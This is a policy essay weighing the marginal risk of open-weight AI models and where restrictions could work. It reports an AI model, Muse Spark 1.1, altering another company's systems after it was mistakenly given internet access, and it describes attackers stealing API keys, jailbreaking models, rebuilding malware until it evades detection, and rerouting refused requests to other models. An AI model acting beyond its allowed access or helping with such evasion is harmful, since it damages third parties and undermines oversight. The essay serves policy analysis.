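Attackers already steal access to hosted models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking activist who used the company's Claude model for a month in the spring of 2026 to attack European political parties, think tanks and news outlets. The activist searched public software packages for other people's API keys, the passwords that let a program use a hosted model at the owner's expense, and ran the attacks entirely on them. This hid the activist's requests among the owners' normal traffic. With Claude's help, the activist exploited an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress and broke into at least four sites. The activist copied about 140,000 records from a campaign management platform, including people's political opinions.

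If attackers can do this with hosted models, losing access to open ones might not hinder them much. But AI companies can monitor only their own services, so the attacks they report will mostly involve hosted models.

### What the AI companies can see

Anthropic's report covers accounts the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, whose methods match those of a known Russian espionage group, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a data theft and extortion gang, broke into a software supplier and took data from about 200 of its customers. They also used an API key stolen from a victim to run attacks for three weeks.

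All these attackers used Claude's ordinary models. Anthropic found no hacking with Fable or Mythos, and cites the stronger safeguards on those models as an explanation. The attackers may also not have needed Fable or Mythos, since OpenAI says that "even capable mid-tier systems" can give attackers a meaningful advantage.

Google found a similar reliance on hosted models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes Chinese groups using software that registers premium accounts in bulk or pools several accounts behind one connection. Some malware also needs a hosted model to work. PromptSpy, a malicious Android program, sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap. Google could disable the accounts behind it, but could not have done so if the program had used a downloaded model. Google also found that Xanthorox, a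 service sold to criminals as an independent model, actually relied on commercial ones.

An attacker who downloads a model and runs it privately never appears in Anthropic's logs, much as someone who failed to get a gun never appears in a survey of armed prisoners. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable cases, not typical ones. The reports therefore prove that some serious attackers use hosted models, but can't show what share of attackers do.

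Google has a wider view because it also investigates break-ins for the victims, but in those cases it often can't tell which model the attacker used. In May 2026 it reported the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about) that it believes someone developed with AI. The code contained textbook explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of AI output. Google doubts the model was Gemini but doesn't know which one it was, so it could have been an open model.

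### What criminals tell each other

Criminal forums provide evidence that doesn't depend on any company's logs. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 forum threads about AI from November 2022 to December 2025 and read about 3,200 of them closely. Most people who used AI used mainstream products such as ChatGPT, largely for ordinary programming, marketing and low-level fraud. Those who wanted hacking tools mostly kept using scripts that others had already written.

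Forum users were very interested in "dark AI" (chatbots advertised as having no safeguards), but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that these chatbots helped beginners. People who claimed to have developed one of them admitted that it was based on GPT-J, a small open model, and that users could get equal or better results by bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards.

Such tricks, known as jailbreaks, became harder to find after late 2024 and usually stopped working within days. Forum users then began to share jailbreaks for open models that run offline. These jailbreaks keep working because the developer can't change a downloaded copy, but the models were slower, needed expensive equipment and gave much worse results. In the formula, s was above zero because some criminals turned to open models when hosted ones became harder to jailbreak, and h was low because the open models were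 a poor substitute.

Forum evidence has its own bias, because professional gangs and state hackers have little reason to discuss their methods there, and a criminal with a profitable technique may keep it quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that sellers would normally advertise a real breakthrough, as they do with other tools. That argument is reasonable for the mass market but less so for a small, skilled group. The researchers' main sample also ends before the large improvements in AI hacking during 2026.

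### Who keeps an open model in reserve

The clearest example of a serious actor using open models comes from political manipulation rather than hacking. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

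According to the user's reports, the wider operation employed hundreds of people and ran Chinese open models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own machines. The staff may have used one of those models instead of ChatGPT to plan the campaign, or they may have planned it themselves. The campaign had little success, and none of its YouTube videos had more than four views by late November. But the case is a fair example of how little one company's refusal may matter to a state agency, and an American ban on Chinese open models would matter even less to a Chinese police force.

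Other users combine both kinds of model. One Chinese defence researcher in Anthropic's report used Claude to write targeting software and connected it to a model on an internal network. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to refine phishing software meant to run on DeepSeek, though DeepSeek is available both as a hosted service and as a download. These users seem to choose hosted models for their quality and use another model for work that they want to hide or that the hosted model refuses.

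Attackers' current preference for hosted models is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if those models became harder to abuse. If hosted models refused every harmful request and nobody could steal an account, an open model would be much more useful to an attacker than it is now, so better safeguards on hosted models increase the harm that open models can add.

### When Claude refuses biologists

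There is much less evidence about biology. Anthropic says it knows of no other private company that has published evidence of possible biological weapons work on its own platform. Its five cases involve working scientists, and it does not claim that any of them intended harm. The cases show how skilled people respond to a refusal, but not what a terrorist would do.

In May 2026 Anthropic's filter blocked a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more harmful. The application came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developer had set it up to send requests that Claude refused to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later built a more elaborate version. An answer from another model could replace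 nearly every refusal on the platform, but Anthropic doesn't name the other models or say how good their answers were.

Another researcher worked with Claude for weeks on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked the work, so the researcher used the weaker Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic estimates gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The filters may still have removed most of the benefit of using AI, because the substitutes were so much worse. A good open model would have given the researcher that benefit despite the filters.

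The filters did not block everything. In another case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on how pox viruses evade the immune system. The research aimed to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it. Removing open models would not have prevented Opus 5 from giving this help either.

### What counts as added risk?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made marginal risk central to this debate and set out the standard way to judge such cases. An analyst should name a specific threat, establish what attackers could already do and how well existing defences work, and only then look for evidence that an open model adds to the danger. The analyst should also ask how easily defences could adapt, and state any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to earlier studies of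 misuse and found that most had skipped some steps.

NTIA, a US government agency, soon adopted the idea. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) acknowledged that people can remove the safeguards from open weights, but concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. NTIA also pointed out that waiting for proof is risky, because evidence of a dangerous ability may appear only after someone has built or released a model that has it.

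The answer also depends heavily on what the analyst compares the model with. A leading open model such as Kimi K3 may add a great deal of danger compared with a search engine, but almost nothing except privacy compared with a strong hosted model used through a stolen API key. Both comparisons are legitimate, because some attackers know how to steal a key and others don't.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people want to carry out a serious attack. Ten are skilled, and each has a 5% chance of success with or without an open model. The other 90 are unskilled, and each has a 0.1% chance without AI. The skilled attackers always evade the restriction, so only the unskilled lose access to the model.

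| What the open model does for the unskilled | Their chance with it | Their chance without it | Expected attacks with it | Expected attacks without it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a lot, and they find no substitute | 2% | 0.1% | 2.30 | 0.59 | 74% |
| Helps a lot, but a substitute is half as good | 2% | 1% | 2.30 | 1.40 | 39% |
| Gives them nothing | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0% |

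In the first row, the restriction prevents three-quarters of the attacks even though it stops none of the skilled attackers. Someone who says that "serious attackers will get it anyway" may therefore be right about the ten skilled attackers but wrong to reject the restriction. But the result depends on how much harm each attack does. If a skilled attacker's success is ten times as harmful as an unskilled one's, the same restriction reduces total harm by only 25%.

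It is unclear which row is closest to the truth. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that dangerous users now differ from the rest more in how well they coordinate AI tools than in technical skill. In its September report, Anthropic went further and said that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks.

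Yet several of the people in that report already had technical skills. Two members of a Chinese group that targeted about 50 organisations were computing undergraduates, and one of them had interned at a security company. The French-speaking activist knew enough to build a scanner for stolen keys. These cases show that AI lets one capable person do the work of a team. Hughes and colleagues found that AI coding tools mostly saved time for people who could already program. Neither source offers much evidence yet that a complete novice can succeed, so the first row is still a prediction for hacking.

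### Testing a model at its worst

A developer can estimate the added danger before release by trying to make the model as dangerous as possible. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, the open model it released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained the model to do as well as it could on dangerous biology and hacking. It still performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. It did slightly better than existing open models on some biology tests, but not by enough to change what attackers could do.

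This is a better test than checking whether the released version refuses dangerous requests, because it measures what an attacker could end up with. But the developer ran it on its own model and set the standard itself. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that comparing each release with existing models means the baseline shifts as new models come out. If eight releases each added 10% to the danger, each could pass because it adds so little, but together they would more than double the danger.

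Özcan and colleagues also report that people soon published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards, so the worst case is the right one to test. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. The gpt-oss result is no reason to be reassured about Kimi K3, a much more capable model that another company released almost a year later.

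In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn against treating the lack of a catastrophe caused by open models as evidence that they are safe. They are right, since an attack that needs a highly capable model can't happen before such a model exists, but the lack of a catastrophe isn't evidence that open models are dangerous either.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reflects the same uncertainty about biology. It reports that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. But making a virus takes more than answers to questions about it, and the experts found it hard to judge how far practical obstacles, such as getting materials, still hold novices back.

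### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If attackers can remove a model's refusals, a developer may do better to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data from which they had filtered text about biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about such threats than unfiltered ones and did as well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, using up to 300 million tokens of text, far better than models protected by earlier methods.

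With the filter, an open model's safeguards can outlast the first hostile user, contrary to the usual view. An attacker would have to find the missing knowledge and teach it to the model, which takes time, money and some expertise that casual misusers lack. Most lawful users would lose nothing, though a vaccine researcher might need the knowledge the filter removes.

Filtering has serious limits, however. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool, so an attacker with the right documents could get around much of the protection. Kimi K3 is also about 400 times as large as the models in the experiment, and a larger model may work out more of the missing information. And as with Stable Diffusion 2.0, filtering a new model achieves less while an equally good unfiltered one is available.

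Filtering is harder to apply to hacking. Finding a security flaw mostly requires knowledge of how programs work, which a model also needs to write and repair them. A developer could filter out collections of attack code, but a model that could not detect flaws would be bad at programming.

### How far ahead are hosted models at hacking?

The strongest hosted models have improved so quickly that evidence from 2025 may be out of date. That year OpenAI (2025) saw attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster", without gaining new kinds of attack. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

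A well-defended real network would be harder to attack than AISI's simulated networks. AISI notes that these have no active defenders or defensive software, and that there is no penalty for setting off an alert.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found a large improvement from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face, to GPT-6 Astra. On real software and hardware, Astra had a success rate of 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category. In tests of complete attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra.

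Open models are only months behind closed ones in hacking. AISI's tests in 2025 put the lag at 6 to 10 months, and Uren reported a more recent figure of 4 to 7 months. But AISI warns that the lag does not predict whether open models will match the jumps in ability that began with Mythos Preview. A six-month lag can mean a small gap in ability one year and a very large one the next.

For now, an attacker limited to open models is probably well behind one who can use GPT-6 Astra freely. OpenAI's safeguards are meant to keep attackers from using the abilities that Irregular measured. If a developer released an equally capable model with open weights, anyone with enough computing power could use those abilities without such safeguards. That release would carry a far higher marginal risk than any open model in the forum study, and attackers' current preference for hosted models would no longer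 be a reason to dismiss that risk.

### Do open models help defenders more?

The industry's open letter argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Defenders have advantages in computer security. A company can examine its own source code before it releases a program, and one fix can protect every customer. Google's AI system Big Sleep has found a flaw that attackers were about to use, and another Google system, CodeMender, writes fixes. If AI can find most of the flaws in a program cheaply, defenders could in principle remove them before attackers use them.

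But after a defender finds a flaw, someone must fix it without breaking anything else, and every user must install the fix. In describing the threat, OpenAI points to old systems that nobody supports and organisations that update irregularly. If a program runs on 10,000 servers and 70% of them get the fix within a month, attackers still have 3,000 targets and may have learned from the fix where the flaw was. The Russian group that automatically rebuilt its malware gained a similar advantage, because it could respond faster than most victims update their defences.

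These arguments are about AI in general, but the dispute over open weights requires comparing open models with hosted ones. Defenders can usually identify themselves and accept monitoring, so they can use a hosted model restricted to vetted users if the provider admits them. Attackers gain more from a model that nobody monitors. On this reasoning, open weights favour attackers, but only if defenders can actually rely on hosted models. Hugging Face could not in July, and some defenders can't send confidential data to an outside company at all.

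Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more. He is especially worried about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Although a software company can send out a fix overnight, producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case.

The other side can reply that attackers also face slow, physical work. They need materials, equipment and practical skill, and a model can't supply the first two. Defenders can obstruct this work, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, as Özcan and colleagues recommend. Such screening protects everyone without restricting any model. Open models can also speed up the search for vaccines and drugs, particularly for scientists whose requests hosted models refuse.

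Still, the case for broad access is weaker in biology than in computer security. Millions of programmers need to understand security flaws for their work, but few people need detailed help making a virus more dangerous, and a provider could plausibly vet most of them. Anthropic concludes that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. This conclusion suits Anthropic, which sells only hosted models, but the company's own cases support it. Someone trying to weaken a pox virus could ask the same questions as someone trying to strengthen one.

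## Where could open weights be restricted, and for how long would it work?

A model passes through several stages before anyone can misuse it. Its developer buys chips, trains the model (perhaps partly on answers from a rival's model), may test it, and publishes the weights. Websites then store copies, cloud companies rent out machines that run them, and businesses build products on them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints", because developers lose control once they publish the weights. The table shows whether each stage is such a chokepoint.

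| Stage | Whom US rules can reach | Ways round the rules | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | A few makers of chips and servers | Smuggling, renting abroad, more efficient training | Chip makers, Chinese firms and researchers |
| Copying a hosted model | The few US companies with leading models | Resold or pooled accounts | Customers who must prove who they are |
| Testing and publication | US developers | Foreign developers publish anyway | US developers of open models |
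| Hosting sites | Hugging Face and other US sites | Foreign sites, file sharing, saved copies | Researchers and small firms |
| Cloud providers | The largest providers | Foreign providers, privately owned machines | Cloud companies and their customers |
| Business use | Companies that obey the law | Misusers ignore the rule | US businesses |

### Chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved a great many. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates the total by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. That would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate's margin of error runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

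Epoch combined two estimates of chip smuggling. For the first, it added up publicly alleged cases of chips leaving the lawful supply chain, which came to nearly 300,000 H100s. It reduced that total to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling becomes public. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each seems to sell. The results, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but the two estimates share some of the same cases, and both depend on guesses about smuggling that nobody has observed.

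Trade records support the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In the largest criminal case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company. They allege in the indictment that most of the servers the front company ordered for the employees went on to China, but the only sum they give for servers that arrived there is $510 million, for April and May 2025.

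Nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without the controls, so these figures don't show that the controls failed. Smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the original price, so the controls work somewhat like a heavy tax. China has about 10% of the AI computing power installed since 2022, compared with 72% for the United States. Epoch estimates that Huawei, China's main domestic supplier, will produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia this year.

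But a shortage of chips has not stopped Chinese companies from publishing strong models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes this to more efficient algorithms and model designs. Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres, which is generally legal. A bill in Congress, RASA, would let the government treat such rentals as exports and make cloud companies verify their users' identities.

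Chip controls may even encourage open release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese startups with few chips struggle to serve customers while training their next model. If a startup publishes its weights, others can run the model on their own chips. So chip controls probably make Chinese models weaker but give their developers another reason to release the weights.

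### Copying a stronger model

Few companies have models worth copying, so distillation looks like a good place for a rule. In November 2026, a joint report on Chinese models by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". It recommends penalizing those who extract them.

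Distillation is hard to prevent because a company that sells a model's answers has to give them to customers, who can then train other models on them. The company can look for accounts that query the model systematically and ask customers to identify themselves, but a copier can spread the queries over many accounts or buy access through resellers. The checks also burden lawful customers, especially those in countries the US government distrusts. Once a distilled model is public, other developers can train on its outputs without dealing with an American company.

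The legal basis for a ban is also shaky. The government's June order against Anthropic treated foreigners' access to a hosted model as an export. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, existing rules don't favour this view, because "theoretical or potential access" doesn't count as a release. The rules also exempt one kind of software from part of the controls, even though a skilled person can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it, much as someone copying a model reconstructs it from its answers.

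No public study shows how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, and the companies that complain most about it compete with those developers. If distillation has saved them a year, blocking it would greatly delay the next open models. If it has saved them only a few weeks, American customers would put up with the checks for little benefit.

### Testing and publication

A release rule is most effective while one company holds the only copy of the weights, but US law applies to only some of those companies. In June 2026, the White House set up a review of advanced models before their release. The review is officially voluntary, but the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes it as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. It omits open models, and Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that it was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

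That is a reason to doubt that the review could have stopped Chinese models, but it doesn't justify exempting American ones. MacCarthy cites Meta, which plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. During a security test, an outside tester's mistake gave the hosted version 1.1 access to the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta could test 1.2 for the same behaviour before release with little burden on anyone else.

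American law has traditionally avoided regulating this stage. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes an export rule of January 2025 that covered the weights of some closed models but exempted published ones. The government later withdrew the rule. A compulsory licence could also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) concludes that nobody knows yet whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include the protections that speech would get.

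Testing standards could influence foreign models through their buyers. An article at Just Security proposes that the US standards agency, NIST, write standards that cloud providers and businesses would adopt voluntarily at first. Federal contracts could later require them, as happened with an earlier NIST guide on protecting sensitive information. This would give Chinese developers that want American customers a reason to make safer models, but it would not stop anyone from downloading an unsafe one.

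### Can hosts and clouds enforce a ban?

MacCarthy's case for a ban depends on the stages after publication, where US law can reach hosts such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He accepts that US law cannot easily reach offshore facilities or foreign companies and their customers. This is a large concession because Tony Peng's objection was about bad actors abroad.

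The argument for restrictions is weaker for hosting sites. According to Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce*, US officials acknowledge that they can't realistically remove copies already downloaded. A ban would still make the model harder to find. Making pirated films harder to find was enough to deter many film pirates, and Civitai's ban on models of real people seems to have kept most of the banned files out of public view.

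Cloud computing looks like a more promising place to restrict open weights, since users have to keep renting it. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. Few parts of the drug trade have ever been as concentrated as the supply of AI computing power. Epoch estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025.

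However, a misuser needs only one willing provider, and the remaining 29% includes many outside the US government's control. Even a provider that complies may not know what runs on its machines. A customer who rents a bare server can load any file under any name, and checking would mean inspecting work that many customers pay to keep confidential. Providers could more easily stop offering the banned model as a ready-made service, which would deter people who can't set it up themselves.

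Restrictions on cloud providers would also become less effective over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the performance of the best models within a year. If an open model gains a dangerous ability four to seven months after a closed one, and a home computer can run an equally capable model twelve months after the closed one, a cloud rule could hold back that ability for five to eight months. The rule may work for longer than that, because benchmark scores can exaggerate how well small models do in long, difficult tasks such as breaking into a network.

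A ban would also have to define which models it covers. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own technology. The Atlantic Council raises some difficult cases: an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, and a modified version that somebody later hosts in Europe. Lawfare reports a similar real case, in which the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen in June. A ban on Qwen would be easy to evade unless it also covered modified versions, which include Rio's model and thousands of others.

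MacCarthy is therefore right that a ban could make a dangerous model unattractive to ordinary users, including casual misusers. A ban could not keep the model from a patient person with access to a foreign server. He says the United States needs China's cooperation to stop such people from getting it.

### American businesses already depend on Chinese models

The joint House report shows how much a ban on business use would disrupt. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each. It estimated that replacing one of them, part of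 a larger system, could take six months.

Neither company had paid or signed a contract with a Chinese developer. Spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely businesses use these models, and the committees found much of the use hard to track. Open Source For You puts Chinese models' share of business traffic on OpenRouter at 45–46%, but that figure excludes companies that run their own copies.

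The two committee chairmen compare Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, Chinese firms whose cheap products spread through rural American phone networks despite an official warning in 2012. Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove them. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairmen's warning that removing Chinese models could likewise take years. The report recommends keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. It also recommends building American alternatives, since it found that no American open model matches the Chinese models' price and performance.

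The comparison with Huawei is imperfect. A phone company can't copy a Huawei mast and needs Huawei for repairs and updates, whereas Airbnb's copy of Qwen will keep working whatever Alibaba does. But a company that wants the next version still depends on the developer continuing to release its weights.

These proposals mainly concern dependence on China and hidden flaws in Chinese models, not criminals. Evidence about displacement is barely relevant to them, because a business that changes supplier has done what the rule intended. A ban on business use would do almost nothing to prevent misuse because, as Peng rightly objects, it would stop legitimate American companies but not bad actors abroad.

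### The decision that matters is in Beijing

Chinese companies publish most of the best open models, so the Chinese government could restrict open weights most effectively. Webster has no doubt that it can stop these companies from releasing weights. The government must therefore have judged the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 an acceptable risk.

China gains a good deal from these releases. They put Chinese technology into products around the world, help startups attract investors and staff, and undercut expensive American rivals. Sharma compares this approach, giving the model away and selling products and services around it, to Huawei's. The House report likewise calls open release a deliberate state strategy and says its money-making stage has begun.

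President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July that China must encourage openness, which many listeners took as a promise to keep releasing open weights. But Webster points out that Xi also said AI should be secure and controllable, and called for better measures against losing control of it. A week later Uren wrote that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would include open weights, and in October the government proposed new AI export controls.

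Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would make China close its models, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would have to use to reach people. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely trigger. American and British government testers rated recent top Chinese models well behind the frontier at hacking, so officials in Beijing may not have felt much danger yet. If that is right, China's interest in restricting open models will grow as the models get better at hacking, even without pressure from Washington.

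A Chinese restriction would probably slow the spread of new abilities more than any American rule applied after publication could, though it would not recall models that are already public, and developers elsewhere would keep publishing. The United States can influence whether China adopts one mainly through negotiation. MacCarthy suggests making access to the US market depend on safety tests for every model, which would give China a reason to cooperate.

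### How many months does a restriction buy?

A restriction on one supplier lasts only until another can offer the same thing. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) cites the lifting of controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 after less than three weeks as evidence of how hard they were to sustain while comparable abilities existed elsewhere. But Anthropic had also agreed to extra safeguards, so the government may have lifted the controls because it got what it wanted.

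Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary with the test:

- On Epoch's general index, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, up from about three in its estimate of October 2025.
- In hacking, Epoch put it at six to seven months in October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the best open model.
- *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

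The last result suggests that public tests overstate the abilities of open models, perhaps because developers train on similar questions. For now, about six months seems a reasonable working estimate of how far open models lag behind the best closed ones in dangerous abilities. This lag exists without any law because the companies with the best models choose not to publish their weights.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this gap an "adaptation buffer", the time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Her article *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) argues against trying to contain dangerous abilities indefinitely. Training the best model at any moment takes enormous resources, so governments can watch the few developers who do it. But the cost of reproducing any given ability, such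 as helping a novice attack a power grid, falls quickly after somebody first achieves it, so a rule against that ability has to cover more people every year.

Nuclear controls work differently because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and the amount needed doesn't shrink each year. Toner writes that if it did, inspectors would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute makes a similar point and adds that even nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

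Toner still supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer. How much a delay helps depends on how long defenders need. Suppose an open model would match a closed model's dangerous ability after six months, and a restriction delays that by three months. Defenders, who start work as soon as the closed model appears, would then have nine months instead of six.

| Time defenders need | Months of exposure without the restriction | Months with it | Reduction |
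|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 0 | None needed |
| 8 months | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 12 months | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 36 months | 30 | 27 | 10% |

The same three-month delay can remove the whole danger or hardly change it. If defenders wait for the open release before they start preparing, the delay doesn't help, because the period of exposure begins later but lasts just as long. Toner therefore puts as much weight on forecasting dangerous abilities as on delaying them.

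### What defenders would have to do

In computer security, some of the buffer is already gone. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes for Firefox to build working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish code changes before users receive the update, so an attacker with an open model can attack users before any of them has the fix.

Software makers would have to shorten that interval to hours, or keep security fixes private until the update is ready. Their customers would have to install updates in days instead of weeks. Toner also proposes training the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure, building the newest models into defensive software before attackers get equivalents, and planning how to recover from a major attack. Software makers could do some of this within six months, but a water utility that runs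 on equipment nobody supports any more could easily need several years.

Defenses against biological misuse take longer to build. Toner, who is not a specialist, offers a rough sketch that includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. A government could require screening fairly quickly if it had the law ready, but vaccines and factories take years. Six months would cover only a small part of that work, so either restrictions on biological abilities must last much longer or the work must begin well before a model has those abilities.

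*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that limits on AI's spread become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that they block good uses along with bad. By contrast, adaptive measures such as faster security updates protect against hosted models, open models and human hackers alike, but their costs fall on everyone who maintains a computer system, not only on AI users.

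Toner doesn't promise that buffers will be long enough. Several new dangers could arrive within a couple of years, or someone could discover a technique that makes models in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer because attackers would already have the weights.

### Does restriction push users out of sight?

Some critics argue that restrictions make misuse harder to see. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes this argument most clearly, in the case of Chinese companies that rent American cloud services. It says that leaving this access open helps the US government see what those companies do and gives it leverage to use later. If Congress closed that access, the companies would turn to smuggled chips or foreign clouds, where American officials see less.

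The evidence that banning open models would make dangerous users harder to track is mostly indirect. After German police closed the pirate site kino.to, its audience spread over many smaller sites, and Americans searched for VPNs when age checks arrived. Both results make it plausible that a ban would scatter the users of open models. But nobody has measured whether such shifts caused investigators to lose track of dangerous users, and keeping users visible helps only if someone is monitoring them. Epoch's estimate implies that Chinese companies obtained huge numbers of smuggled chips even while they could rent chips abroad.

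The argument is weaker for open weights because someone running a downloaded model on a private machine is already unsupervised. If that person has to get the file from a foreign site instead of Hugging Face, investigators lose a download record at most. They would lose more if a ban on American clouds drove a criminal from a provider that complies with court orders to one that doesn't.

The argument is stronger against strict limits on hosted models. Anthropic could see the requests about the chikungunya virus that the virologists' platform sent to Claude, but not what happened after the platform sent the refused ones to another company's model. Every refusal by a monitored model gives users a reason to try one that nobody monitors, and they lose less by switching as open models improve.
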